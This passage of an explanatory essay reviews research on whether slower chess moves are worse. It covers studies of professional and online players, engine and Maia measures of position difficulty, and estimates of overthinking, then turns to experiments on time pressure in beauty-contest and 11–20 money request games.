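No engine could examine every line to that depth, because players typically have about 30 legal moves. Stockfish skips most moves that look poor and follows some important ones, such as checks, beyond the set depth. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, the 2022 version of the study, the engine searched 6.5 million positions on average to reach a depth of 24. A full search to that depth would cover more positions than that even if players had only two legal moves at every turn.

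Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, give an example of how to score a human move. Black's best move was to put a knight on b4, after which White would have led by 0.95 pawns. Black captured on b2 with the queen instead, and White led by 1.14 pawns, so the move was 0.19 pawns worse than the best one.

In the main analysis of the 2026 study, this capture and a blunder that lost the queen would both count simply as failures to play the best move.

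### Which moves did the researchers compare?

The data cover more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games that professionals played in person between 2014 and 2017. The tournaments include national championships and World Championship qualifiers.

| Format | Typical time for each player | Games | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | At least 2 hours | 1,497 | 80,633 |
| Rapid | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | 1,007 | 62,825 |
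| Blitz | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 1,181 | 73,945 |

All the players had an Elo rating of at least 2,500. Elo is the standard measure of chess strength, and a player has to reach 2,500 at some point to become a grandmaster. Sunde and colleagues left out each player's first 15 moves because professionals memorise openings and often play them without much thought.

The measure of complexity is the number of positions the engine searched to reach a depth of 22. The evaluation gap is the difference in score between the best and second-best moves, which is 0.3 pawns in the example with White's two moves.

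Their regression has the form

best move = β × decision time + effects of time budget, complexity and evaluation gap + player-game effect + move-number effect + position effect + error.

The model uses fixed effects for player-game and move number, and controls for whether the player is more than half a pawn ahead or behind. With these controls, β is how much the chance of playing the best move differs with an extra minute of thought.

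### How much worse are slower moves?

The table gives β in percentage points, before and after the researchers controlled for time budget, complexity and evaluation gap.

| Format | Before these controls | After these controls |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| Rapid | −13.4 | −10.8 |
| Blitz | −66.6 | −55.0 |

Chance can't explain these results. The standard error of the classical estimate after controls, for example, is only 0.05 points.

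In the classical games of the 2022 version, players chose the best move 56.5 percent of the time. They took 2.7 minutes per move on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2 minutes. At a drop of 1.8 percentage points per minute, a move that takes 4.2 minutes longer is about 7.6 percentage points less likely to be the best one.

The controls reduce the loss by about a fifth in each format, so measured difficulty explains some of it. Players do worse in harder positions. In classical games, they are about 14 percentage points more likely to find the best move if it beats the next one by a pawn than if the two are equal. When the engine has to search twice as many positions, players are 2 points less likely to find the best move in classical games and 4.6 points less likely in blitz.

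An extra minute is ordinary in a classical game but is a third of a blitz player's starting time, so the table does not show that thinking is thirty times as harmful in blitz as in classical chess. A fairer comparison is how much extra thinking goes with the same loss in each format.

| Format | Extra time that goes with a loss of about 4.5 points | Share of a player's time for a 60-move game |
|---|---|---|
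| Classical | 2.5 minutes | 2.1% |
| Rapid | 25 seconds | 1.7% |
| Blitz | 5 seconds | 1.7% |

Sunde and colleagues also sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups by speed and compared each group with the fastest, using the same controls. The chance of playing the best move fell almost linearly from the fastest group to the slowest, and by similar amounts in all three formats. The result therefore doesn't come only from quick, obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece, or from a few moves that took very long.

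The similarity between formats also suggests that slower moves are worse because players in every format spend the largest share of their time on the positions they find hardest, and make the most mistakes there. If thinking itself caused the mistakes, five extra seconds in blitz would have to do as much harm as two and a half extra minutes in classical chess, which seems less likely.

### Where is the loss largest?

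Sunde and colleagues also tested whether the loss per minute depends on the situation. In classical games, the loss is 2.1 points per minute when all three measures are at their averages. It shrinks by 0.3 points for every ten extra minutes on the clock, and grows by 0.3 points when the engine has to search twice as many positions.

The evaluation gap makes a bigger difference. If the average gap is the same as in the 2022 version, a slow move loses about 3 points per minute when the two best moves are equally good. The loss falls to 1.7 points per minute when the best move is a pawn better than the next, and disappears when it is about 3.5 pawns better. The rapid and blitz estimates have the same signs, but the evidence for a link with complexity is weak in those formats.

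The researchers infer that long thinking does not make up for complexity, and that intuition and experience may matter most in complex or unclear positions. But when the two best moves are equally good, missing the engine's top-ranked move does not weaken a player's position. Suppose a player spends ten minutes choosing between moves that the engine scores at +0.50 and +0.49, and plays the second. Her choice counts as a slow mistake even though it will never affect the game.

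We can avoid this problem by measuring how much each move loses, in pawns. The researchers did this in the 2022 version, using a scale that compresses large losses, and slower moves were still worse. Each extra minute was associated with an additional loss of roughly a hundredth of a pawn, so the difference over ten minutes was about half of what Black lost by capturing on b2 with the queen. This average is small, but it may combine many harmless choices with a few serious blunders.

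On this scale, the links with difficulty reversed. The loss per minute was larger when one move was clearly best and smaller in complex positions. That makes sense, because a player loses much by missing the best move only when it is much better than the alternatives. Slower moves are worse by either standard, but we can't say in general that long thinking goes with the worst results when the options are close.

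### Did the engine measure the wrong kind of difficulty?

A position that takes an engine a long time may be easy for a grandmaster, and vice versa. Sunde and colleagues therefore tried other measures of difficulty. They used the depth at which the engine first found the move it finally recommended, which is usually low when a player is in check and has few ways out. They also used the number of legal moves and how much the engine's score changed as it searched deeper. The loss per minute stayed about the same with each measure.

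They also used Maia, an engine trained to predict the move a person would play, whether or not it is good. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, explains that the engine does not look ahead because searching made its predictions worse. Its choice is roughly the move that looks most natural at first sight. The paper also reports that a version trained on players rated about 1,900 predicted 46 percent of the moves of players rated 1,100. No version of the ordinary engines in the comparison did better at any skill level.

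Players in the professional games were more likely to find the best move when Maia's choice was closer to it in value. This suggests that Maia captures part of what makes a position easy for people. But the loss per minute remained when the researchers controlled for this gap in value.

Maia is a rough guide to what a grandmaster finds difficult. As *Maia-2* (2024) explains, the original Maia consists of nine versions for different skill levels, from 1,100 to 1,900. Sunde and colleagues used the 1,900 version for players with ratings of at least 2,500. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score

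1 / (1 + 10^(−600/400)) ≈ 97 percent

of the available points. Online and tournament ratings aren't fully comparable, but the difference in skill is clearly large. Maia's predictions also get worse for players whose ratings are further from those it was built for, so it will often miss what a grandmaster recognises immediately.

Even a grandmaster version of Maia would make the same prediction for every player of the same strength, so it would not capture how perceived difficulty differs between those players or changes for one player from day to day.

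The researchers also looked separately at positions where Maia's natural-looking move was the best one and positions where it was not. Slower moves were worse in both groups, but more so in the first. Slow moves were less likely to be best even in the second group, where a player whose first idea is wrong should need time to find something better. Perhaps the extra thought didn't help, or perhaps the players who found the best move quickly already knew the pattern, while the others had to search for it and often failed.

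When Sunde and colleagues counted Maia's move as the right answer instead of Stockfish's, the loss per minute was even larger. This adds little evidence about move quality, because it may only mean that players choose natural-looking moves quickly.

### What if the position is exactly the same?

Researchers could remove every difference between positions by comparing the moves many people made in the same one. Middlegame positions rarely repeat, but simple endgames do. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, including kings and pawns. Computers have solved these positions, so we know the result of each with perfect play. The researchers defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

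The study used online games in which each player had three minutes. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even compared with others who faced exactly the same position.

Everyone faced the same position, so it can't explain that difference. Some players probably knew the endgame and moved at once, while others had to work it out. Anderson and colleagues did not compare each player's slower moves with the same player's faster ones, so their result may partly reflect that better-informed players are faster. However, a position's perceived difficulty depends partly on how unfamiliar it is to the player.

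They also found some common endgames in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In others, strength made no difference. So a single number can't describe how hard a position is for every player.

### Surprises, phases of the game and player strength

A player may be slow because her opponent has surprised her. In the paper's 2022 version, players replied 15 seconds faster when their opponent had played the engine's best move. They took about 8 seconds longer for each extra minute the opponent had spent on his move.

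Surprises like these could make a player both slow and inaccurate. But when Sunde and colleagues controlled for several measures of how surprising the last move was, slower moves were still worse. The same was true when they left out positions where the opponent had just captured a piece or given check, and when they controlled for the time and quality of earlier moves. This last result makes it less likely that players think for a long time mainly to influence the opponent, even though doing so makes their own move worse.

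Slower moves were worse in middlegames and endgames, in short and long games, and whether the player was winning or losing.

The loss per minute also showed no sign of depending on the player's strength. The professionals differ a good deal in skill, since a player rated 2,800 should score about 85 percent against one rated 2,500. But even the weakest of them are far better than almost all other chess players, so the loss per minute may still be different for amateurs.

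### Does it help to have more time left?

In the 2022 version, each extra minute on the clock was associated with a 0.19-point lower chance of playing the best move. With controls for decision time, complexity and the evaluation gap, each extra minute was associated with a 0.06-point higher chance.

They attribute the change of sign to decision time, which explains only part of it. Players spent about 0.1 minutes longer on a move for each extra minute they had left. In this version, each minute of decision time was associated with a loss of 1.64 points, so the longer thinking accounts for about 0.16 points, or roughly two thirds of the change from −0.19 to +0.06. The rest comes from complexity and the evaluation gap, because players with more time left tended to face positions that were harder by the engine's measures.

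The original −0.19 is therefore not evidence that a full clock makes people play badly. The +0.06 is harder to interpret, but it could reflect the lower stress that Sunde and colleagues suggest.

Some other evidence fits this. In the three-minute games that Anderson and colleagues studied, blunders became much more common as a player's clock approached zero, but the blunder rate hardly varied with the time left when players had more than about ten seconds. In classical chess, players receive extra time after their fortieth move and are often short of time just before it. In the 2022 version, moves 30 to 39 were about 1 percentage point less likely to be the best move. The difference rose to 4.3 points after the researchers controlled for decision time and difficulty.

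The selection problem from the exam example could produce the same pattern, because it arises whenever researchers compare decisions that took equally long. It could also explain why the difference for moves 30 to 39 grew.

The association is small enough for selection to explain all of it. An extra half hour on the clock is associated with only a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of playing the best move, or +0.06 points per minute. Stress probably causes mistakes in the last few seconds, but this association is weak evidence that it matters during the rest of the game.

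### How do players compare with an engine of their own strength?

Zegners and colleagues dealt with difficulty differently. They took about 106,000 moves from classical games and had a weakened version of Stockfish choose a move in each position. This version searched only to depth 12 and played at a rating of about 2,700, close to the professionals' level. A much stronger engine then scored both the human's move and the weakened engine's.

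Suppose a player's move loses 0.19 pawns, but the weakened engine's move would have lost 0.30. She missed the best move but did 0.11 pawns better than an engine of similar strength. If a position is equally hard for both, its difficulty should largely cancel out in this comparison. The player's and engine's moves were equally good in 60 percent of cases.

In this comparison, a larger time budget looks helpful even without controlling for decision time. An extra hour on the clock was associated with a chance of doing better than the weakened engine that was 3.9 percentage points higher, and a chance of doing worse that was 2.5 points lower. These figures are better evidence for the value of time than the +0.06 because they don't hold decision time constant, but they are still imperfect because a hard game can leave a player short of time.

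Slower moves differed in quality from the weakened engine's more often. After Zegners and colleagues controlled for the time left and several other factors, an extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.2-percentage-point higher chance that the player did better or worse than the engine. The chance of doing worse was 1.5 points higher, and the chance of doing better was 0.7 points higher. These estimates contradict their abstract, where they write that faster decisions depart from the engine's standard more often.

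Slow moves are more often worse than the weakened engine's, but they are also more often better. We would expect this pattern if players think longest in difficult positions, where both they and the engine are more likely to miss the best move. A player can beat the engine only when the engine misses the best move, and in easy positions both usually find it. If long thinking simply made players' moves worse, we would expect slow moves to beat the engine's less often.

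Zegners and colleagues suggest that experts play well quickly because experience lets them recognise good moves. This is plausible. It is also consistent with the explanation that slower moves are worse because the positions are harder, since a position is easy for someone who recognises it.

### Would players do better if they moved sooner?

The estimate of −1.8 points per minute in classical chess could have very different causes. Suppose each unit of hidden difficulty (difficulty the controls miss) lowers the chance of playing the best move by 8 points. Then, by the formula for omitted-variable bias, every row of this table gives the same estimate.

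| True effect of an extra minute | Hidden difficulty that goes with an extra minute | Estimate | Effect of stopping a minute earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 0.35 units | −1.8 | −1 point |
| None | 0.225 units | −1.8 | None |
| −1.8 points | None | −1.8 | +1.8 points |

In the first row, for example, the estimate is 1 − 8 × 0.35 = −1.8.

These numbers are invented but not extreme. In the classical games, loss differs by about 8 points between positions where the best move is half a pawn better than the next and positions where the two are equal. The first row requires only about a third of that difference in positions for each extra minute.

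Players were slower and less accurate in positions that were measurably harder. According to the estimates in the 2022 version, when the best move was a pawn better than the next, players took 34 seconds less than when the two were equal, and found the best move 13 percentage points more often. The same pattern probably holds for difficulty that wasn't measured. Together with the similar results in blitz and classical chess, this makes the third row the least likely of the three. But we can't tell from the data which of the first two is closer to the truth, or rule out that some of the extra thinking did harm.

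Sunde and colleagues infer that perceived difficulty is the explanation from the fact that slow moves are worse even after the controls. This is a weakness, because almost any negative association would fit that explanation. Still, the explanation needs no unusual assumptions, and the evidence from Maia and from repeated endgames supports it.

Sunde used stronger words in *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release about the study from his university, LMU Munich. If measurable difficulty is constant, he said, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The study compared moves by the same person, but this sounds like a comparison between slow and fast people. It also sounds as if the thinking causes the bad decisions. Elsewhere in the press release, Sunde more cautiously explains that a person who thinks for longer may find the problem harder.

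The news site Rediff went further in its headline, *Why Less Thinking Time Can Improve Strategic Decisions* (2026). A grandmaster who took that as advice and cut a minute from each of her slow moves would have more time for the rest of the game, but if the first row of the table is right, she would play those moves a little worse.

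## Do chess players spend their time where thinking pays?

A sensible player spends more time on some moves than on others. If she thinks longest when a quick move would probably be a mistake, her slow moves may be worse than her quick ones even though the extra time improves them. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested whether online players divide their time this way by measuring how much a player could gain from thinking in each position.

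### What does a deeper search add?

Russek and colleagues had the Stockfish engine choose a move in each position twice. At depth 1, it judged the position after each possible move without looking at any replies. At depth 15, it looked 15 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, which is enough to play better than a grandmaster. The researchers then used the deep search to score both choices, and converted the scores into chances of winning based on the results of real games. The *benefit of computation* is the difference:

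benefit = chance of winning after the deep search's move − chance of winning after the shallow search's move.

In one example, Black can capture a pawn on f2 with the queen, and the shallow search picks this move. But the capture takes the queen away from Black's king, and White can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The deep search instead moves the queen to f5, offering a trade of queens that stops the attack. If Black had a 50 percent chance of winning after the trade and no chance after the capture, the benefit would be 0.5.

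In another example, capturing on e5 with a rook is the best move at both depths, so a player loses nothing by trusting her first impression, and the benefit of thinking longer is zero.

A person's first impression differs from a shallow engine search. A grandmaster may see White's attack at a glance, and a beginner may overlook the rook capture. But the results were similar with other engines and other ways of choosing the quick move.

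### What can a player know before she thinks?

The benefit of computation depends on what the deep search finds, which a player can't know until she has done the thinking. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an *expected benefit*, which is how much she would gain on average by learning the true values of the five most promising moves and then choosing the best. They treated her first impression of each move as an uncertain estimate of its value.

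In a simpler case, the player has only two moves. At first sight, one gives her a 55 percent chance of winning and the other 50 percent. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the second move could easily be better, and learning the true chances would raise her probability of winning by 3.5 points on average. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, she would gain less than 0.1 points on average and might as well play the 55 percent move immediately.

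Thinking longer can have a high expected benefit even when it turns out to have no actual benefit. In one endgame, the shallow search rates moving the king to a6 only slightly above the alternatives. A deeper search confirms the choice, because every other move allows White's plan to succeed. A player who thinks for a long time here and then plays her first idea has gained nothing in hindsight, but she was right to check. The same may be true of some of the twenty-minute thinks that the former competitive player regretted in *Time Trouble Misery*.

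This calculation still gives the player some information she wouldn't have. It uses the difference between each move's shallow and deep scores as the standard deviation for that move, so it assumes she knows how wrong her first impression is likely to be, though not in which direction.

### Do players think longer where it pays?

The researchers applied these measures to 12.5 million games that people played in 2019 on Lichess, a popular chess website. They left out the first 14 moves of each game, counting both players' moves, because players often know them by heart.

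Players thought longer where the benefit was higher in all eleven time formats. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Both differences are about 1.1 percent of a player's starting time.

As the benefit of thinking longer increased, thinking time rose quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the benefit. If it followed the square root exactly, a rise in the benefit from 0 to 0.4 would go with twice as much extra time as a rise from 0 to 0.1.

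The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the actual benefit was zero, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher. So they seem to respond to how uncertain a position looks, not only to mistakes that a deep search would prevent.

Stronger players were only modestly better at spending their time where thinking longer helped. Within a game, the correlation between a player's move times and the benefit of thinking longer was only about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on format and rating. Most of the variation in thinking time therefore has other causes.

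These results help explain why slow moves can be worse. A high benefit means the quick choice is a serious mistake, so players who take longer in such positions do so where they are most likely to go wrong.

The low correlations show that players are far from perfect at recognising these positions. Russek and colleagues also studied mostly amateurs in fast games, so we can't use their result to estimate how much of the loss that Sunde and colleagues found among professionals comes from players thinking longer in dangerous positions. But it does show that players tend to allocate time as the difficulty explanation requires.

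### Why do players spend time on nearly equal moves?

The evaluation gap measures something different from the benefit of computation. If an opponent captures a queen and the only good reply is to recapture, the gap is very large, but the benefit is probably zero because the reply is obvious. If the only good move is a quiet defence that a player would miss at a quick look, the gap and the benefit are both large.

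On average, players seem to find decisions easier when there is a large gap between the best move and the next best. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) examined about 3,300 moves from 1,000 online blitz games by players rated at least 2,000. They moved faster as the gap grew, and took longest when it was about a tenth of a pawn. Memorised openings were an exception, because players often chose quickly between moves that the engine scored as almost equal.

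This looks like overthinking, in the sense of spending more time than the choice is worth, because a player who confuses two moves that differ by a tenth of a pawn loses very little. But she doesn't know how close the moves are until she has compared them, and she also has to check that neither is a blunder. She may have spent most of her time ruling out worse moves.

Barthelemy also uses the peak to estimate how finely strong players can distinguish between moves. In his model, a player choosing between the best two moves picks the better one with probability

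P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/0.1)),

with the gap in pawns. This gives 73 percent for a gap of a tenth of a pawn and over 99 percent for half a pawn. Sunde and colleagues' professionals did much worse than that, since even a gap of a whole pawn raised their chance of finding the best move by only about 14 percentage points. The time at which players hesitate most is therefore a poor guide to how accurately they choose.

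### Can equal positions be harder for one side?

A position can also be harder for one player than the other without the engine score showing it. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. These positions arose 16.1 million times in the Lichess games Park analysed from October 2025.

For each position, Park compared White's results with what the players' ratings predicted. If the ratings predict that White will score 52 percent of the points but White scores 44 percent, the position has a skew of 8 percentage points in Black's favour.

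A skew like this could be due to chance, or to a few people who know the position unusually well. Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between members of the same group, so that no account contributed to both measurements. If a position's skew in one group was 10 points higher than that of other positions from the same opening, it was about 6.9 points higher in the other group. The two groups' skews matched more closely for positions with more games, which suggests that much of the gap between 10 and 6.9 was noise. The pattern reappeared in games from June 2026, including those between accounts absent from the October analysis.

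Most skews were small, typically about 2 points. But in 71 positions, both groups had a skew of at least 5 points in the same direction. A 5-point skew is about the advantage a player gets from being rated 50 rating points higher.

Park then looked at how long players spent on their next move in these positions, adjusting for the time format and the stage of the game.

| Player to move | Average thinking time |
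|---|---|
| On the side that does better | 2.5 seconds |
| In a similar position with little skew | 3.2 seconds |
| On the side that does worse | 4.2 seconds |

Players on the worse side took 67 percent longer than players on the better side. Across all the positions, 84 percent of the link between skew and thinking time remained when Park compared each player's times with that player's own average, so the difference was not mainly due to slow players ending up on the worse side.

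One explanation is that the worse side has harder decisions. Another is that players on the better side have studied the position at home, so they can reply quickly while their opponents have to work out what to do. Park can't separate the two, but in either case the position is probably harder for the player on the worse side.

Spending an extra second or two on one move could have made some players lose, but it is unlikely to have decided many games, and the link between skew and thinking time was about as strong in slower games, where a second matters less. Park also had no measure of move quality, so the players on the worse side may have lost because of mistakes they made much later.

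The evaluation gap did not distinguish the 71 positions from the others. A researcher who controls for both the engine's score and the gap could therefore still miss much of this difference in difficulty. Other engine measures captured some of it. For example, the score tended to change more in the 71 positions as the engine searched deeper.

### How much is a second worth?

A player may think longest in the right positions and still think too long in all of them. To find out whether she does, we need to know how much it hurts her to have less time left on her clock.

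Russek and colleagues estimated how much spending time on a move lowers a player's chance of winning. They compared how often players won with different amounts of time left, in positions with similar engine scores. They included only moves where the opponent still had a reasonable amount of time, because both players' clocks tend to run down together. Doubling the time spent on a move more than doubled the drop in the player's chance of winning, and the drop was larger when the player had less time left.

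A simple formula with these properties is

cost of thinking for t seconds = a(t/T)ᵇ,

where T is the time left, a sets the size of the cost and b is greater than 1. The longest time worth spending for a given benefit is then T × (benefit/a)^(1/b). With a = 1 and b = 2, a player with 300 seconds left should spend up to 30 seconds for a gain of 1 percentage point, and up to 60 seconds for a gain of 4 points. With 100 seconds left, she should spend only a third as long.

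This would explain why thinking time rises more slowly as the benefit grows, but the same pattern appears in many tasks for other reasons. For instance, decision times often rise with the logarithm of the number of options.

Given the measured harm from using up time, players should have moved faster and faster as their time ran down within a game, but they were slowest when they had an intermediate amount left. Knowledge of openings may explain the quick moves at the start, but players still adjusted less to the time on their clocks than the measured harm would justify.

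### Do players stop at the right moment?

Howard directly tested whether players think for longer than is worthwhile, by comparing how much another second of thought improves a player's chances of winning with how much having one less second on the clock reduces them.

He used Lichess games from April 2017, in formats from 15 seconds to 15 minutes per player. To estimate how much spending a second lowers a player's chance of winning, he calculated how that chance changed with the player's remaining time, given the engine's score and the opponent's clock.

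The gain from extra time is harder to measure because slow moves tend to be the hard ones. Each extra second a player took was associated with a move about 0.04 pawns worse in three-minute games and about 0.02 pawns worse in five-minute games. To account for this, Howard compared the same player at the same turn, with a similar engine score, in two neighbouring formats. When the extra time came from playing five-minute instead of three-minute games, each extra second improved the move by about 0.03 pawns.

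He then converted the improvements into chances of winning, while holding the clocks fixed. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Format | Gain from one more second of thought, at most | Cost of losing one second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 minute | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 0.058 | 0.106 |
| 10 minutes | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 15 minutes | 0.070 | 0.015 |

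Howard compared each format with the next shorter one, so the gains are averages over all the extra seconds. Because the early seconds of thought help more than the later ones, these averages are upper limits on the gain from the last second.

In one-minute games, another second of thought improved a player's move enough to raise her chance of winning by at most 1.1 percentage points, but having one less second on the clock lowered it by 1.7 points. Overall, she was at least 0.6 points less likely to win. The evidence is strong for the 30-second and one-minute formats but weaker for five-minute games, where the result is no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons Howard made.

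Howard estimates that players in these three formats spend about 40 percent too long thinking. He reaches this rough figure by assuming that the gain is half the cost. With the numbers in the table, his method gives 24 to 35 percent, but the real excess could be larger because the gains are overstated. The average move in a one-minute game takes 1.6 seconds, so the excess there is probably around 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

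### Who thinks too long, and when?

Weak players had the most trouble dividing their time. In 30-second games, all but the best fifth of players thought too long. The weakest two fifths did so in one-minute and five-minute games, and the weakest fifth did so in three-minute games. Howard found no clear sign that the best players divided their time badly in any format, but his test could miss small errors.

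Players also tended to think too long when they had little time left, most clearly in games of three minutes or less. They sped up, but not enough. In the 2021 version of the study, Howard described this as bad players "under-adjusting" their attention when time is short.

Howard found no clear case of players thinking too briefly. He looked for one by comparing each format with the next longer one, which understates the gain from thinking. In ten-minute games, the gain still appeared larger than the loss (0.054 versus 0.030 points per second), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

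He sorted moves by the player's rating and the time on her clock, not by the kind of position. A player could pass his test even if she thought too long about obvious recaptures and too briefly about hidden threats, as long as the errors balanced out. The weak correlations that Russek and colleagues found make this plausible, but nobody has measured what players gain and what they lose by thinking longer for each kind of position.

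In one-minute games on Lichess, the clock turns red and the site plays a beep when a player has ten seconds left. Players moved faster after the beep, and their mistakes grew by about 0.37 pawns on average. Weaker players reacted more strongly.

The beep lowered the quality of the players' moves. Howard argues that it probably helped them anyway, because they had been spending too much time on small improvements. But he infers this from his estimates of the benefits and drawbacks of thinking longer, and did not show that the beep made players win more often. He acknowledges that some players may have sped up too much.

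### Does thinking help beyond the current move?

Howard counts only the gain on the current move, so he could mistake planning for overthinking. A player who spends three seconds on a move may also have worked out her next one. He replies that if he were making this mistake, strong players and players with plenty of time would appear to overthink the most, since they are the most likely to plan ahead, but he found the opposite.

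A player might also think longer to improve at chess. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,873 Lichess players who each played hundreds or thousands of games over months or years. Players who spent more time planning their moves improved more, and so did players who encountered a wider variety of openings.

Schut and colleagues suggest that planning lets people learn from imagined games as well as real ones. If so, thinking for a long time could be worthwhile even if it makes a player lose the game. But people who think for longer may also be more ambitious and study more between games, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the thinking. Howard argues that learning is a poor reason to use up clock time, because players can analyse the game for as long as they like afterwards.

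Thinking also gives the opponent time to think, a drawback that Howard's calculation leaves out. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, models a game in which both players prepare during a move but only the mover's clock runs.

In his numerical example, a player can make a safe move worth nothing or launch an attack worth 1 if her opponent has no defence ready. She needs four units of analysis before she can attack, and completes two in each period. Her opponent needs four units to find the defence, and completes one in each period while she thinks and one more on his own turn.

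| Periods she thinks | Her analysis | His analysis when he replies | Her best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

She should think for exactly two periods and then attack. A third period of thinking improves her analysis, but it also gives her opponent the time he needs to defend, so she loses her advantage.

The model makes the strong assumptions that each player can see exactly how much the other has prepared and that nobody can try an attack before finishing the analysis. Seven doesn't estimate how much real players gain from thinking on their opponents' time. In Sunde and colleagues' study, professionals replied more slowly after their opponents had thought for longer, although preparation should have made their replies faster. They may have prepared and still needed longer, because a position that is hard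 for one player is often hard for the other.

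## Does giving people more time improve their decisions?

When people choose how long to think, hard decisions can cause both longer thinking times and more mistakes. A deadline avoids this problem if it is the same for easy and hard decisions, because the time allowed then doesn't depend on difficulty. Experimenters have imposed deadlines in several games, and in chess the tournament rules and the choice of format similarly limit thinking time.

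### Guessing in fifteen seconds

In *Time is money*, Kocher and Sutter (2006) had people repeatedly play a modified p-beauty contest. Some players had 15 seconds for each choice, while others were under practically no time pressure. Players with the 15-second limit earned less, and their choices moved towards the equilibrium more slowly.

The hurried players earned less as a group, so the players' pay presumably did not come from a fixed prize, unlike in Gill and Prowse's game. This makes the result more informative about decision quality.

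In the first round, the hurried players chose similar numbers to the others. The two groups' choices differed more in later rounds, so the extra time may have helped mainly with learning from earlier rounds. People may also take less care over a first choice when they know they can correct it in the next round.

In another test, Kocher and Sutter kept the 15-second limit but paid some players more for answering sooner. These players decided significantly faster, and their decisions were no worse. In passages reproduced in Decision Science News' *Time is Money*, Kocher and Sutter add that the decisions were slightly better on average, though this could be due to chance. They suspect that the chance to earn more made players concentrate harder, which made up for the lost time.

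If paying people for speed also makes them try harder, it doesn't isolate the effect of time either, because the extra effort could hide a loss from thinking for less time. *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (Carow and Witzig, 2024) cites Kocher and Sutter as finding that time pressure did not make decisions worse. That is true of their payments for speed, but their deadline did make decisions worse.

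### Can haste bring players closer to equilibrium?

Gill and Prowse mention an experiment by Lindner and Sutter (2013) with a more puzzling result. It used the 11–20 money request game, in which two players each ask for a whole number of units of money from 11 to 20. Each player receives what she asked for, and a player who asked for one unit less than the other receives 20 more units. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

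Lindner and Sutter gave people 15 seconds to read the instructions and decide. People made fewer sophisticated choices than without the limit, but their choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium.

To see how both can be true, we need the equilibrium. Players have to randomise in it, because anyone who knew her opponent's number could usually gain by undercutting it by one. A player who asks for 20 gets 20 for certain, so every other number she uses must also earn 20 on average. Asking for k earns

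k + 20 × (chance that the opponent asks for k + 1).

This equals 20 if the opponent asks for k + 1 with probability (20 − k)/20. So the opponent must ask for 20 with probability 1/20, 19 with probability 2/20, and so on down to 16 with probability 5/20. The remaining 5/20 goes to 15, and nobody asks for less, since asking for 14 would earn only 19 on average.

| Request | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
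|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose that people with plenty of time reason one to three steps ahead, and that a third of them choose 19, a third 18 and a third 17. To match the equilibrium, 55 percent of them would have to change their number. If a deadline makes half of them pick any number from 11 to 20 at random, their guessing moves the group closer to equilibrium. Some of the guesses land on 15 and 16, so only 40 percent of the whole group would have to change.

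Average earnings in this example fall from 22.4 to 19.3 units, so closeness to equilibrium is a poor measure of decision quality, as it was in the guessing game. Lindner and Sutter's result therefore doesn't show that deciding quickly helped anyone. It may not show much about shallow reasoning either, because fifteen seconds is little time even to read the rules, and some people may have chosen before they understood the game.

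### Looking up fewer payoffs

Researchers can learn more about a deadline's effects by recording which information people look at. In *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang (2018) studied 29 games in which each player picks one of a few actions and a table shows the payoffs for every combination. Players used a mouse to open the boxes that contained the payoffs. The researchers tested whether people adapt to tighter time limits by searching for less information and switching to simpler rules. According to Gill and Prowse, players who had only 20 seconds to search and decide did both.

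A simple rule might be to ignore the opponent's payoffs and choose the action with the highest average payoff for oneself. Suppose a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| She goes up | 8 | 2 |
| She goes down | 4 | 4 |

Up pays 5 on average and down pays 4, so a player following the rule goes up. If the opponent always earns more by going right, she gets 2, but she would have got 4 by looking at his payoffs and going down. If he always earns more by going left, she gets 8, and looking at his payoffs would not have changed her choice. The shortcut lowers her payoff only in the first case, so we can't conclude that people decided worse just because they used simpler rules.

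Practice can also remove the harm caused by time pressure. Sutter and colleagues (2003) found that responders in an ultimatum game rejected more offers when they were under time pressure, and each rejection left both sides with nothing. The difference disappeared as people repeated the game.

### What would she have chosen earlier?

Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), in *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, found a way to follow the same person's choice as she thinks, instead of only comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one.

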